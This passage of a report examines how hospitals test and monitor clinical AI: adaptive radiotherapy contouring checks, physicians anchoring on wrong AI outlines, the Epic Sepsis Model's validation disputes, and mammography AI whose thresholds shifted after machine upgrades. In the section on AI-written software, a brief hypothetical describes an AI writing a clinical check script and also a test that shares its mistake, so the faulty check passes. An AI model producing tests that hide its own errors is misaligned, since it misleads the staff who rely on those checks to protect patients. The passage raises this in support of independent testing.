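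Their spinal results also included a false alarm. The hospital uses the name "spinal cord" for an outline of the whole spinal canal, while the vendor's tool outlines the cord and canal separately, so comparing structures by name alone made the new version look worse than it was.

Both studies support keeping the commissioning cases and rerunning them after every upgrade. But most of the Texas cases had ordinary anatomy, so they could not show how the new version handles unusual patients.

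### A new plan at every visit

Conventional radiotherapy usually delivers the same plan for weeks. Before the first session, physicists can deliver the plan to a phantom and measure the dose. But bladders fill and tumours shrink, so doctors add a safety margin around the target. Daily-adapted radiotherapy, also called online adaptive radiotherapy, aims to reduce this margin by making a new plan at each visit. One common system for treating the pelvis works as follows:

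1. The machine scans the patient on the treatment couch.
2. AI outlines nearby organs such as the bladder and rectum, and a doctor corrects them.
3. Software uses these organs to estimate how the anatomy has moved, and transfers the target from the original planning scan. The doctor reviews it.
4. The planning system produces a new plan, which a doctor and a physicist approve before treatment.

Physicists commission the process that produces the new plans, because they cannot measure each plan on a phantom while the patient is on the couch. A 2024 white paper from ASTRO, cited in *Development of a phantom‐based end‐to‐end QA workflow for online adaptive radiotherapy*, recommends end-to-end tests that include the contouring and replanning.

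Staff then check each plan, a step the IAEA calls case-specific QC. *MRI-enhanced online adaptive radiotherapy by virtual integration of a standalone MRI simulator* (2026) describes one centre's checks. A second program recalculates the dose independently, and at least 95 per cent of points must agree in a test that allows a 3 per cent difference or a 1 mm shift. If the average opening between the collimator leaves is under 8 mm, the plan may be too complex to deliver accurately and needs extra measurements. A script compares the target's volume and the monitor units with those in the original plan, with a 20 per cent threshold for each.

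The second calculation is a good safeguard when software changes, because it would expose a serious dose error whether or not the vendor had recently updated the planning system. It is quick enough to use while the patient waits. It works because both programs calculate the same physical quantity, which physicists have already measured during commissioning.

It offers no such protection against a wrong outline, because both programs use the same contours. If the target is outlined 10 mm too low, they will calculate matching doses for the wrong region. The volume comparison will not help either, since an outline can move without changing volume.

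Other errors arise after the check. *Validation of a patient‐specific quality assurance tool for offline analysis* points out that tests done before treatment cannot reveal a fault during delivery or a change in the patient's anatomy. Some centres therefore examine the machine's records after treatment. Crowe and Kairn, in *Retrospective log‐based quality assurance of real‐time MLC adaptation*, reviewed 1,566 treatments on a machine that moves its collimator leaves in real time. They found a rare error, which the vendor then corrected worldwide.

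### How much of an error reviewers correct

Doctors tend to leave much of a wrong outline in place. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, gave 13 physicians target outlines for bladder cancer that three methods had transferred from an earlier scan. The researchers chose 13 small regions where two of the methods disagreed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks showed the right position. The physicians did not know which method had produced each outline.

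In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that started further from the truth remained the less accurate of the two after correction. On average, the physicians left about 70 per cent of the original error, with individual physicians ranging from 43 per cent to all of it. Those with more than two years' experience did only moderately better than beginners.

Even when the researchers combined all 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus outline, about 62 per cent of the error remained. All 13 had started from the same wrong outline, much as the two planners in Edinburgh had used the same wrong method. With a 3 mm safety margin, 23 per cent of the regions would still have received too little radiation. A 7 mm margin reduced this to 8 per cent, but wider margins expose more healthy tissue and lose part of the benefit of adapting the plan.

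The study took place at one hospital, deliberately used difficult regions, and did not have physicians draw the target from scratch for comparison. Some of the remaining error may therefore be due to how hard the boundary was to see, and not only to trust in the software.

Wang and colleagues found signs of the same influence in routine work. Before their hospital introduced its first tool, the tool's outlines of healthy organs had an average Dice score of 0.80 against the doctors' final versions. Once doctors started from the tool's outlines and edited them, the score rose to 0.88 with the same model. The researchers concluded that the tool may have guided the doctors. After the upgrade the score reached 0.95, which on its own could mean that the model was better or that doctors trusted it more. Senior oncologists who did not know which version they were seeing clearly preferred the new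 one, so in this case the model had improved.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests how strong the effect can be. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers and to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

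Reviewers can also miss errors because they do not know where to look. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, asked five physicists to review 20 automated prostate plans, some with planted mistakes in the prescribed dose or the safety margin. The mistakes imitated a user's typing errors, not bad AI contours. The physicists caught 80 per cent of the wrong prescriptions. Two missed every wrong margin. The other three caught every wrong margin but also rejected many correct ones, and even the most accurate of them accepted only 63 per cent of the correct margins. Adding "NonStandardMargin" to the outline's name did not help. The researchers recommend default margins, warnings when a user changes them, and automatic checks.

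Training also affects whether reviewers catch errors. In an earlier test of automated planning (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*), the staff who approved contours at one step had not been trained to check them, and they caught none of the errors.

In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom found that gross failures were extremely rare for healthy organs in the head and neck. They think hospitals may soon be able to stop inspecting every contour, but only if accurate automated checks replace that inspection. This condition is important because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of good outlines may be poorly prepared for the next bad one.

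Until such checks exist, departments can make careless review less likely. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends protected time, checklists, and particular attention to places where the dose falls steeply. It also lists deliberately introducing errors as a way to measure bias, which is the most useful of its suggestions because it would show a department how many mistakes its reviewers miss. Clinicians may also need to draw some cases by hand. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) warns that they could otherwise lose the skill, leaving them least able to help with the complex cases where the tools fail most often. It suggests that software could highlight the parts of an outline where the model's confidence is lowest, although this would not expose errors made with high confidence.

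### Clinical software written with AI

Physicists write many small programs themselves, including scripts that check treatment plans, and they increasingly use AI to write them. *AI‐coded radiation therapy software requires unique quality assurance* (Witztum, Wang and Wang, 2026) debates whether such code needs its own kind of quality assurance. Alon Witztum argues that it does, and Yi Wang argues that it does not.

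Witztum worries that AI can write convincing code with mistakes that are hard to anticipate, such as a wrong unit conversion or a wrong assumption about an organ's name. Suppose a script checks the dose to any structure called "SpinalCord" and silently skips a patient whose spinal cord is labeled "Cord". If the same AI also writes the test, it may use "SpinalCord" there too, and the script would then pass.

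He would scale the extra checks to the risk. The department would record which parts the AI wrote, and with which model and prompts. Someone with clinical knowledge would independently review the code and ask whether the developer wrote the tests before or after it, and whether anyone had run it on representative local data. Testers would also try to break the program by entering unexpected units, coordinates and names, leaving out data and interrupting the workflow.

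Yi Wang replies that regulators and engineering standards already require manufacturers to test their software, however they wrote it. Hospitals cannot see a commercial product's code, so they could not answer most of Witztum's questions. He adds that no rise in safety incidents has been linked to AI-written medical software. Witztum answers that nobody would see such a rise, because vendors need not disclose their use of AI and incident reports do not record who or what wrote the code.

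Wang's argument is stronger for commercial products, where a hospital can test only what the software does, while Witztum's is stronger for programs written in the hospital, which have no manufacturer or regulator behind them. Wang accepts that these programs raise a separate question, and he too would test them against known results and unusual cases and document the process. He also points out that people who test their own code can repeat their own mistakes, and that the established remedy is to have someone else test it. For a script that checks patients' plans, someone other than its author should therefore choose the test cases and work out the right answers without using the AI that wrote the code.

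## The Epic Sepsis Model: use without local testing

A doctor can check an AI tool's outline of the bladder by eye, but a sepsis warning is harder to check because the illness may not have developed yet. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment improves patients' chances of survival, but the first signs are vague.

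Epic Systems makes the electronic record system that 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Within that system it offers the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The first version combines weighted items from the record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and antibiotics. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

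Epic built this version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The company released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it although outsiders had published little evidence about it. Researchers at the University of Michigan later blamed this on loose federal regulation and the ease of adding a model to a hospital's existing record system. They also criticised the spread of confidential performance documents that no independent reviewer had checked, in a passage quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*.

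### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined the model's scores from 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the model ranked patients. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

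The hospital sent alerts at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. At that threshold the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

Tech Brew (2021) reported Epic's reply that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without "the required validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment". In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company adds that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed.

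The argument about the threshold is weak. The AUROC covers every threshold, so a different one would not have raised it, and a higher one would have missed more cases. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but they were one in every 38 patients flagged. Epic was right that a hospital should test the model before using it.

Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objects that hospitals bill inconsistently and clinicians miss some cases. He accepts that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition.

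Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which scores counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
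| Scores before staff ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Those orders enter the record and can raise the score, so the score partly reflected what the doctor already suspected. Early scores also rest on less data, which would make any model less accurate. Even so, a warning is most useful before the doctor has acted, and at that stage the model predicted sepsis no better than chance.

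Other hospitals got different results. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One hospital reported 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis after it introduced the alerts. Some of that reduction may not be real, because the hospital identified cases by billing codes and greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases.

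### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new model combines many small decision trees. It predicts sepsis by an international definition called Sepsis-3, which requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Researchers usually infer that an infection was suspected from orders for cultures and antibiotics. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use.

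Three large evaluations appeared in 2026. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers four health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio that were already using the model's alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of Epic's general version, without local training, at three hospitals around Boston.

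| | Encounters | Trained locally | AUROC per patient | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. At the four health systems, the old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 while running silently in the background. The new version scored 0.80 to 0.90 there, even when the researchers ignored everything after the clinicians' first relevant order. The Massachusetts result is less clear. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy before treatment, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. In the earlier Michigan study, that test was the order that most often came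 first.

No study compared the model with and without local training at the same hospital. The version without local training scored 0.86, which is within the range of the locally trained versions, so these results support local testing more strongly than local training.

Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it expected. Even the 60 per cent overstates the model's performance, because it excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's scores are unreliable during that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of Michigan's cases, and with them included, the model flagged only about 42 per cent.

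Per-patient results also understate the number of false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for each true one when they counted patients, but 24 when they assessed the scores hour by hour. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The per-patient results were better partly because patients without sepsis usually stayed only a few hours, which left less time for a false alarm.

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later, useful alerts. The two larger studies found much higher AUROCs for individual scores, from 0.75 to 0.86 over the next 4 to 12 hours, so the Boston figures may partly reflect the method or the lack of local training. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should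 test the model with silencing switched on.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### What each test would have shown

An acceptance test of the model's first version would have compared the installed copy with Epic's figures, using Epic's definition of sepsis. Michigan's copy would probably have passed, because it reached 0.87 when the researchers counted every score. That is above Epic's range, although the researchers defined sepsis differently.

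The test could still have found a faulty connection, such as one that kept a laboratory result from reaching the model. That risk remains with the second version, because staff have to match each of the model's inputs to an item in their own records. Local training also changes the model, so Epic's results from other hospitals are only a rough guide to how it should perform.

With commissioning, the hospital would have chosen a definition of sepsis, decided to count only early scores, and run the model silently on its own patients before switching on the alerts. It would then have seen that the model ranked patients poorly and how many alerts staff would have to answer.

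Dutta and colleagues did almost exactly this with the second version. They trained it on patients from early 2023 and tested it on others from March to August 2024. They used three definitions, which gave very different numbers of cases:

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

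At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21 per cent of visits and found 82 per cent of the Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. It ranked patients most accurately in the emergency department and least accurately in intensive care, where almost everyone is very ill. A hospital can use such figures to decide where to show alerts and how many nurses it needs to respond to them.

Commissioning matters more for this model than acceptance because sepsis has no agreed standard like the one for radiation dose. A contract that promises an AUROC of 0.8 means little unless it also defines sepsis and states which scores count. A regulator can help with this. Bayesian, which has a rival tool cleared by the FDA, spent years working with the agency on reliable definitions, tests at varied hospitals and a monitoring programme, according to MedCity News (2026). Its representative, Saria,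 describes clearance as only a minimum.

Small hospitals would struggle to repeat the Massachusetts test. The group's two smallest hospitals together had 102 Sepsis-3 cases in five and a half months, too few to measure the model's sensitivity precisely at either hospital.

### When staff heed the warnings

A sepsis alert can change the outcome used to judge it, whereas measuring an accelerator's beam does not alter the beam. If the alert works, it leads staff to treat the patient, and the treatment may prevent the sepsis. The record then shows an alert for a patient who never developed sepsis, and the hospital counts a successful warning as a false alarm.

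Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless an alert leads to earlier treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 70 of those 100. The hospital first runs it silently, then switches on the alerts. Staff treat flagged patients early and prevent 40 cases at first, then 60 as they gain practice. The model and the patients stay the same.

| | Silent running | Alerts prevent 40 cases | Alerts prevent 60 cases |
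|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases recorded | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged beforehand | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| Unflagged patients who developed sepsis | 3.75% | 3.75% | 3.75% |

A monitoring team that looked only at sensitivity would conclude that the model was failing and might switch it off just when it was preventing the most sepsis. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect on a published model that predicts patient deterioration. Its apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as staff acted on more alerts and treatment worked better, although the model had not changed.

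Alerts can also make a sepsis model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 criteria for a case include an order for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the false alarm is counted as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, though the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced. When both effects are present, a hospital cannot tell from the figures alone whether it is overestimating or underestimating its model.

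### Ways to measure a model in use

The most reliable remedy is to withhold the alerts for some randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. It is also the hardest to justify once staff rely on the model. In the example above, the hospital would have to hide the alerts for 1,000 patients to observe 100 cases unaffected by them. About 40 of those patients would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented.

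A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by randomising when it first introduces the alerts. It could score patients on every ward but show the alerts on only half the wards, chosen at random, for the first few months. The silent wards would show how accurate the model is, and comparing the two groups would show whether the alerts help patients. Some patients would get the alerts late, but at that stage nobody would know whether the alerts did more good than harm. The main drawbacks are the delay, the extra work and results that describe only the launch period. Yasir Tarabichi, a co-author of the study at four health systems, had already led a randomised trial of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department, so hospitals can run such trials. Testing is harder once hospitals depend on the alerts, which is why Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test both versions silently.

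Tracking deaths or other outcomes is easier and withholds nothing from patients. But deaths might fall because of the season or a change in treatment, or stay the same because nurses ignore an accurate model.

Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction that estimates how many cases the alerts prevented and adds them back. Suppose staff treat 160 more patients per 1,000 than before the launch, and early treatment lowers those patients' risk by 25 percentage points. The alerts would then have prevented about 40 cases. Adding these to the 30 flagged cases in the middle column gives 70 out of 100, the model's true sensitivity.

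The correction worked well in simulations, but it depends on knowing how much the treatment helps. If the hospital thought the alerts had prevented only 20 cases, it would calculate a sensitivity of 62.5 per cent. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, which makes the benefit hard to estimate from ordinary records. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, but Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes, so hospitals cannot yet apply the method directly to this model.

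The table's last row suggests an easier check. The share of unflagged patients who develop sepsis stays the same however well the alerts work, as long as the model influences staff only through its alerts. If that share rises, the hospital should investigate, although the cause may be a change in its patients. To detect a rise, the hospital needs a baseline from silent running, which it cannot obtain cleanly once the alerts are on.

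### Which hospitals test their models

Many American hospitals that use predictive models do not test all of them locally. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Nong and colleagues found that 65 per cent of hospitals used such models. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had tested accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested for bias, as Healthcare Dive reported.

The figures have since improved. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of users checking all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2024, and the share checking them for bias rose from 45 to 57 per cent. In 2024, 58 per cent monitored models after installing them. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, gives higher figures, 82 per cent for checking accuracy and 79 per cent for monitoring models in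 use, because it also counts hospitals that evaluated only some of their models. Hospitals reported all these figures themselves in a survey, and a "yes" could mean a six-month silent trial or a brief look at last month's alerts.

Local testing was less common at hospitals that had low operating margins, were outside a larger health system, or had not built their own models. A hospital that switches on a model supplied with its record system is therefore less likely to test it. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggest that possible reasons include cost, a lack of technical staff and a belief that nobody requires the test.

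Most of the published tests come from large academic centres, whose results may not apply to these hospitals. Epic's model might work better at a small community hospital than it did at Michigan, since both versions worked best where patients were less seriously ill. Without a local test, the hospital would not know this and would have little basis for choosing between thresholds of 14 and 37.

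## Breast-screening AI after changes to the X-ray machine and to the model

The best threshold for Epic's sepsis model differed between hospitals. In breast screening, the best threshold for an unchanged AI model has also changed within a single service, because engineers upgraded the software on its X-ray machines. A vendor can also replace the model itself. A hospital has to test for both kinds of change, because a test that detects one can miss the other.

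Britain invites women aged 50 to 71 for a mammogram every three years. Two people read each mammogram, and when they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step called arbitration. Services recall about 4 or 5 of every 100 women screened, and roughly 1 of those 100 turns out to have cancer. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, are the best evidence of what the readers missed, but it takes three years to count them all.

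### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

Mia, a program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, scores each mammogram from 0 to 1 for suspicion of cancer. In a 2023 simulation on 275,900 mammograms, Sharma and Ng found that one human reader plus Mia did at least as well as two human readers at every site and on every make of X-ray machine.

Researchers in Aberdeen got a very different result when they ran Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women the local service had screened between 2016 and 2019. At the vendor's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled nearly half the women. The service used five Hologic machines of the same model. Mia's developers had used images from an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated the program on this one.

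The researchers then gave the vendor 16,204 of the local examinations with their outcomes, so that it could choose a threshold for Aberdeen. The new threshold lowered the recall rate but exposed a second problem. On four of the five machines, the monthly recall rate jumped on a different date for each machine. Data stored with the images showed that engineers had upgraded each machine's software on that date. The fifth machine had no upgrade during the study.

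Before the upgrade, Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3 to 13.2 per cent. Afterwards it ranged from 23.8 to 38.6 per cent. The first human reader's rate hardly changed, so a sudden change in the women attending was an unlikely cause. The vendor calculated separate thresholds for images taken before and after the upgrade, 0.2712 and 0.4319. The researchers tested them on 45,444 examinations that the vendor had not used to set them:

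| | Recall rate | Cancers flagged, of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold of 0.1117 | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, separate thresholds before and after the upgrade | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The local thresholds would have spared about 16,000 women a recall but missed 21 cancers that the preset threshold would have caught. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which the human readers had not detected at screening.

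Rerunning a reference set of old mammograms would have missed the upgrade's effect, because neither the model nor the stored images had changed. Monitoring the recall rate on current patients would have revealed a change this large within days, but a smaller change would take many more cases to detect.

### Why recalls can triple when the ranking stays the same

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 1,000 women from 0 to 100, and the clinic recalls everyone who scores 30 or more. Ten of the women have cancer. After an upgrade, each woman would score 10 points higher with no change in her breasts.

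| Score before | Score after | Women without cancer | Women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 10–29 | 800 | 0 |
| 20–29 | 30–39 | 130 | 1 |
| 30–39 | 40–49 | 40 | 2 |
| 40 or more | 50 or more | 20 | 7 |

Before the upgrade, the clinic recalls the 69 women in the bottom two rows, 9 of whom have cancer, for a recall rate of 6.9 per cent. After the upgrade, scores in the second row also reach the threshold of 30, so the clinic recalls 200 women and finds one more cancer. The AUROC is about 0.97 both times because it depends only on the order of the women's scores, which has not changed. Raising the threshold to 40 restores the original 69 recalls.

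A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would therefore miss the problem, whereas one that counted recalls could see it the same day.

If the machines are upgraded at different times, a woman who scores 25 on one machine would score 35 on another until they all have the new software. With a single threshold, whether she is recalled would depend on which machine took her X-ray.

Real changes are not always this tidy. If a new machine or setting alters images of cancers differently from images of healthy breasts, the order changes too, and no threshold can fully correct it. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found signs of this in eastern Switzerland. They ran one commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine:

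| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, out of 100 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Women flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Best threshold for that machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Cancers found at screening that the program also flagged, at that threshold | 58 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 25 of 33 |

Even with a threshold chosen for the Philips machine, the program missed 8 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on that machine's images. A company executive told the researchers that most of the program's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The researchers think this is the most likely explanation, but the way the Philips machine processes its images could also be responsible. The number of cancers is small, and the researchers chose each threshold on the same cases they tested it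 on, which probably made the results look better than they would be on new patients. Still, the vendor had licensed the program for all three machines, and Blum and colleagues conclude that a service may have to stop using an AI tool on a particular machine.

The AI's scores may also depend on how staff use the X-ray machine. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* describes a study of 28,278 mammograms in which a higher X-ray exposure lowered an AI model's specificity but not the radiologists'. A physicist who approves a small change in exposure because the images look just as good could change the AI's recall rate.

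### Silent running in London

Two London screening services discovered a similar shift before it could affect anyone's care. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's program on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British services. The program found more cancers than the first human reader and recalled slightly more women. They then ran it silently at the two London services, which have 12 screening sites, from November 2023 to February 2024.

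The team had set each service's threshold using mammograms that were about eight years old. After roughly two weeks it reviewed the recall rates and reset both thresholds:

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Program, after the reset | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

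Few diagnoses were available after two weeks, so the team based the reset on recalls. It wanted to keep the program's recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's and the predicted number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual level. After the reset, the program's recall rate was at the 2-point limit in service 1 but still more than 5 points above the human readers' rate in service 2.

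The new thresholds did not change how well the program ranked the images. The AUROC, calculated per breast, was 0.98, the same as on the old mammograms. The silent run included only 73 cancers, too few to rule out a modest decline.

Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes for the shift, including newer machines and human readers who had become more selective. Among the older mammograms, the program recalled 10.9 per cent of women imaged on the newer Hologic model, which was used in Aberdeen, and 6.3 per cent of those imaged on its predecessor. The team had also chosen thresholds to favour finding cancers over avoiding recalls.

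Using the human reader as the comparison was a good choice. If many women attend for the first time one week, human readers and the AI will both recall more of them, and the gap between their recall rates may stay much the same. A fixed limit on the AI's recall rate of, say, 8 per cent would give a false alarm. But human readers change too, especially if they see the AI's output.

Resetting a threshold by recall rate can also hide missed cancers. Suppose a failing detector makes cancers harder to see and raises the scores of healthy breasts. A higher threshold would bring the recall rate back to normal, but screening would miss more cancers. Recalls can guide a quick correction, but the hospital still has to count the cancers later and have a physicist check the machine.

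### Freezing the machines in Aberdeen

In 2023 the Aberdeen service began using a newer version of Mia on current patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study, in which two people read every mammogram as usual without seeing Mia's output. If Mia flagged a woman whom they had not recalled, senior readers looked at her mammogram again. They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found.

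Because of the earlier experience, the service paused changes to the machines' hardware and software for the roughly seven-month study. But the software had already changed before the study began. The thresholds came from the earlier Aberdeen mammograms, taken with versions 1.7 and 1.8 of the machine software, and by 2023 the machines were running version 1.10. The vendor advised recalibrating Mia first, but the researchers had neither the time nor the necessary approvals.

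Mia flagged 14.6 per cent of the women, compared with 13.0 per cent in the earlier test. The researchers suggest natural variation or the new machine software as possible reasons. The difference is too large to be sampling error alone in a group of nearly 11,000 women, but the study cannot separate the effects of the new machine software, the change to Mia and month-to-month variation in recall rates.

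A pause in equipment changes is reasonable for a seven-month study, because it lets researchers measure the benefit of AI without those changes affecting the results. A screening service could not keep this up for years, because detectors and X-ray tubes wear out and the service would have to refuse software that corrects faults or improves images for the human readers. A long freeze would also leave several years of changes to install at once, making it harder to find out which one had affected the AI.

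It would be better to upgrade one machine at a time. In the earlier study, the Aberdeen service's upgrades happened to be staggered, which made the cause easy to identify. The service could run the AI silently on images from the upgraded machine while two people read them, and compare the AI's recall rate there with its rates on the other machines. Once staff had set and checked a new threshold, they could upgrade the next machine. This takes more readers for a few weeks, so a service that has already halved its human reading would need to keep extra readers available.

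The consequences of a sudden rise in AI recalls depend on how the service uses the AI. In GEMINI, senior readers would have had more cases to review, but most of the cases they did review took them under 30 seconds. If AI replaced the second reader in a service that screens 1,000 women a month, a rise in its recall rate from 10 to 30 per cent would send up to 200 more cases a month to arbitration.

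GEMINI also had a fault that no test of the model could have found. An old coding error ended the radiographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the mammograms of 4,992 women (29.1 per cent) never reached Mia. Mia's rules excluded another 1,260. Every woman still had two human readers, so nobody missed routine care. If Mia had been the second reader, the service would have needed to notice the missing results and find a person to read those images. A daily count of mammograms taken and AI results received would have revealed the fault.

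### A new version of the model in Norway

When the vendor changes the model, the hospital can run the same old mammograms through both versions. Any difference in the scores must come from the software.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 screening examinations from two Norwegian centres. Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. Between the versions, the vendor had redesigned the model and trained it on more data.

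| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, cancers found at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| AUROC, with interval cancers included | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| All examinations scoring 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening scoring 10, of 737 | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers scoring 10, of 200 | 90 | 89 |
| Women recalled by radiologists but free of cancer scoring 10, of 3,071 | 774 | 963 |

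The new version is better overall, and the share of examinations with the top score barely changed, so a service would not have seen a jump like the one in Aberdeen. But it did worse for some women. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 fell below it. In three of those 11, both radiologists had judged the mammogram at least moderately suspicious. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it, so the total hardly moved.

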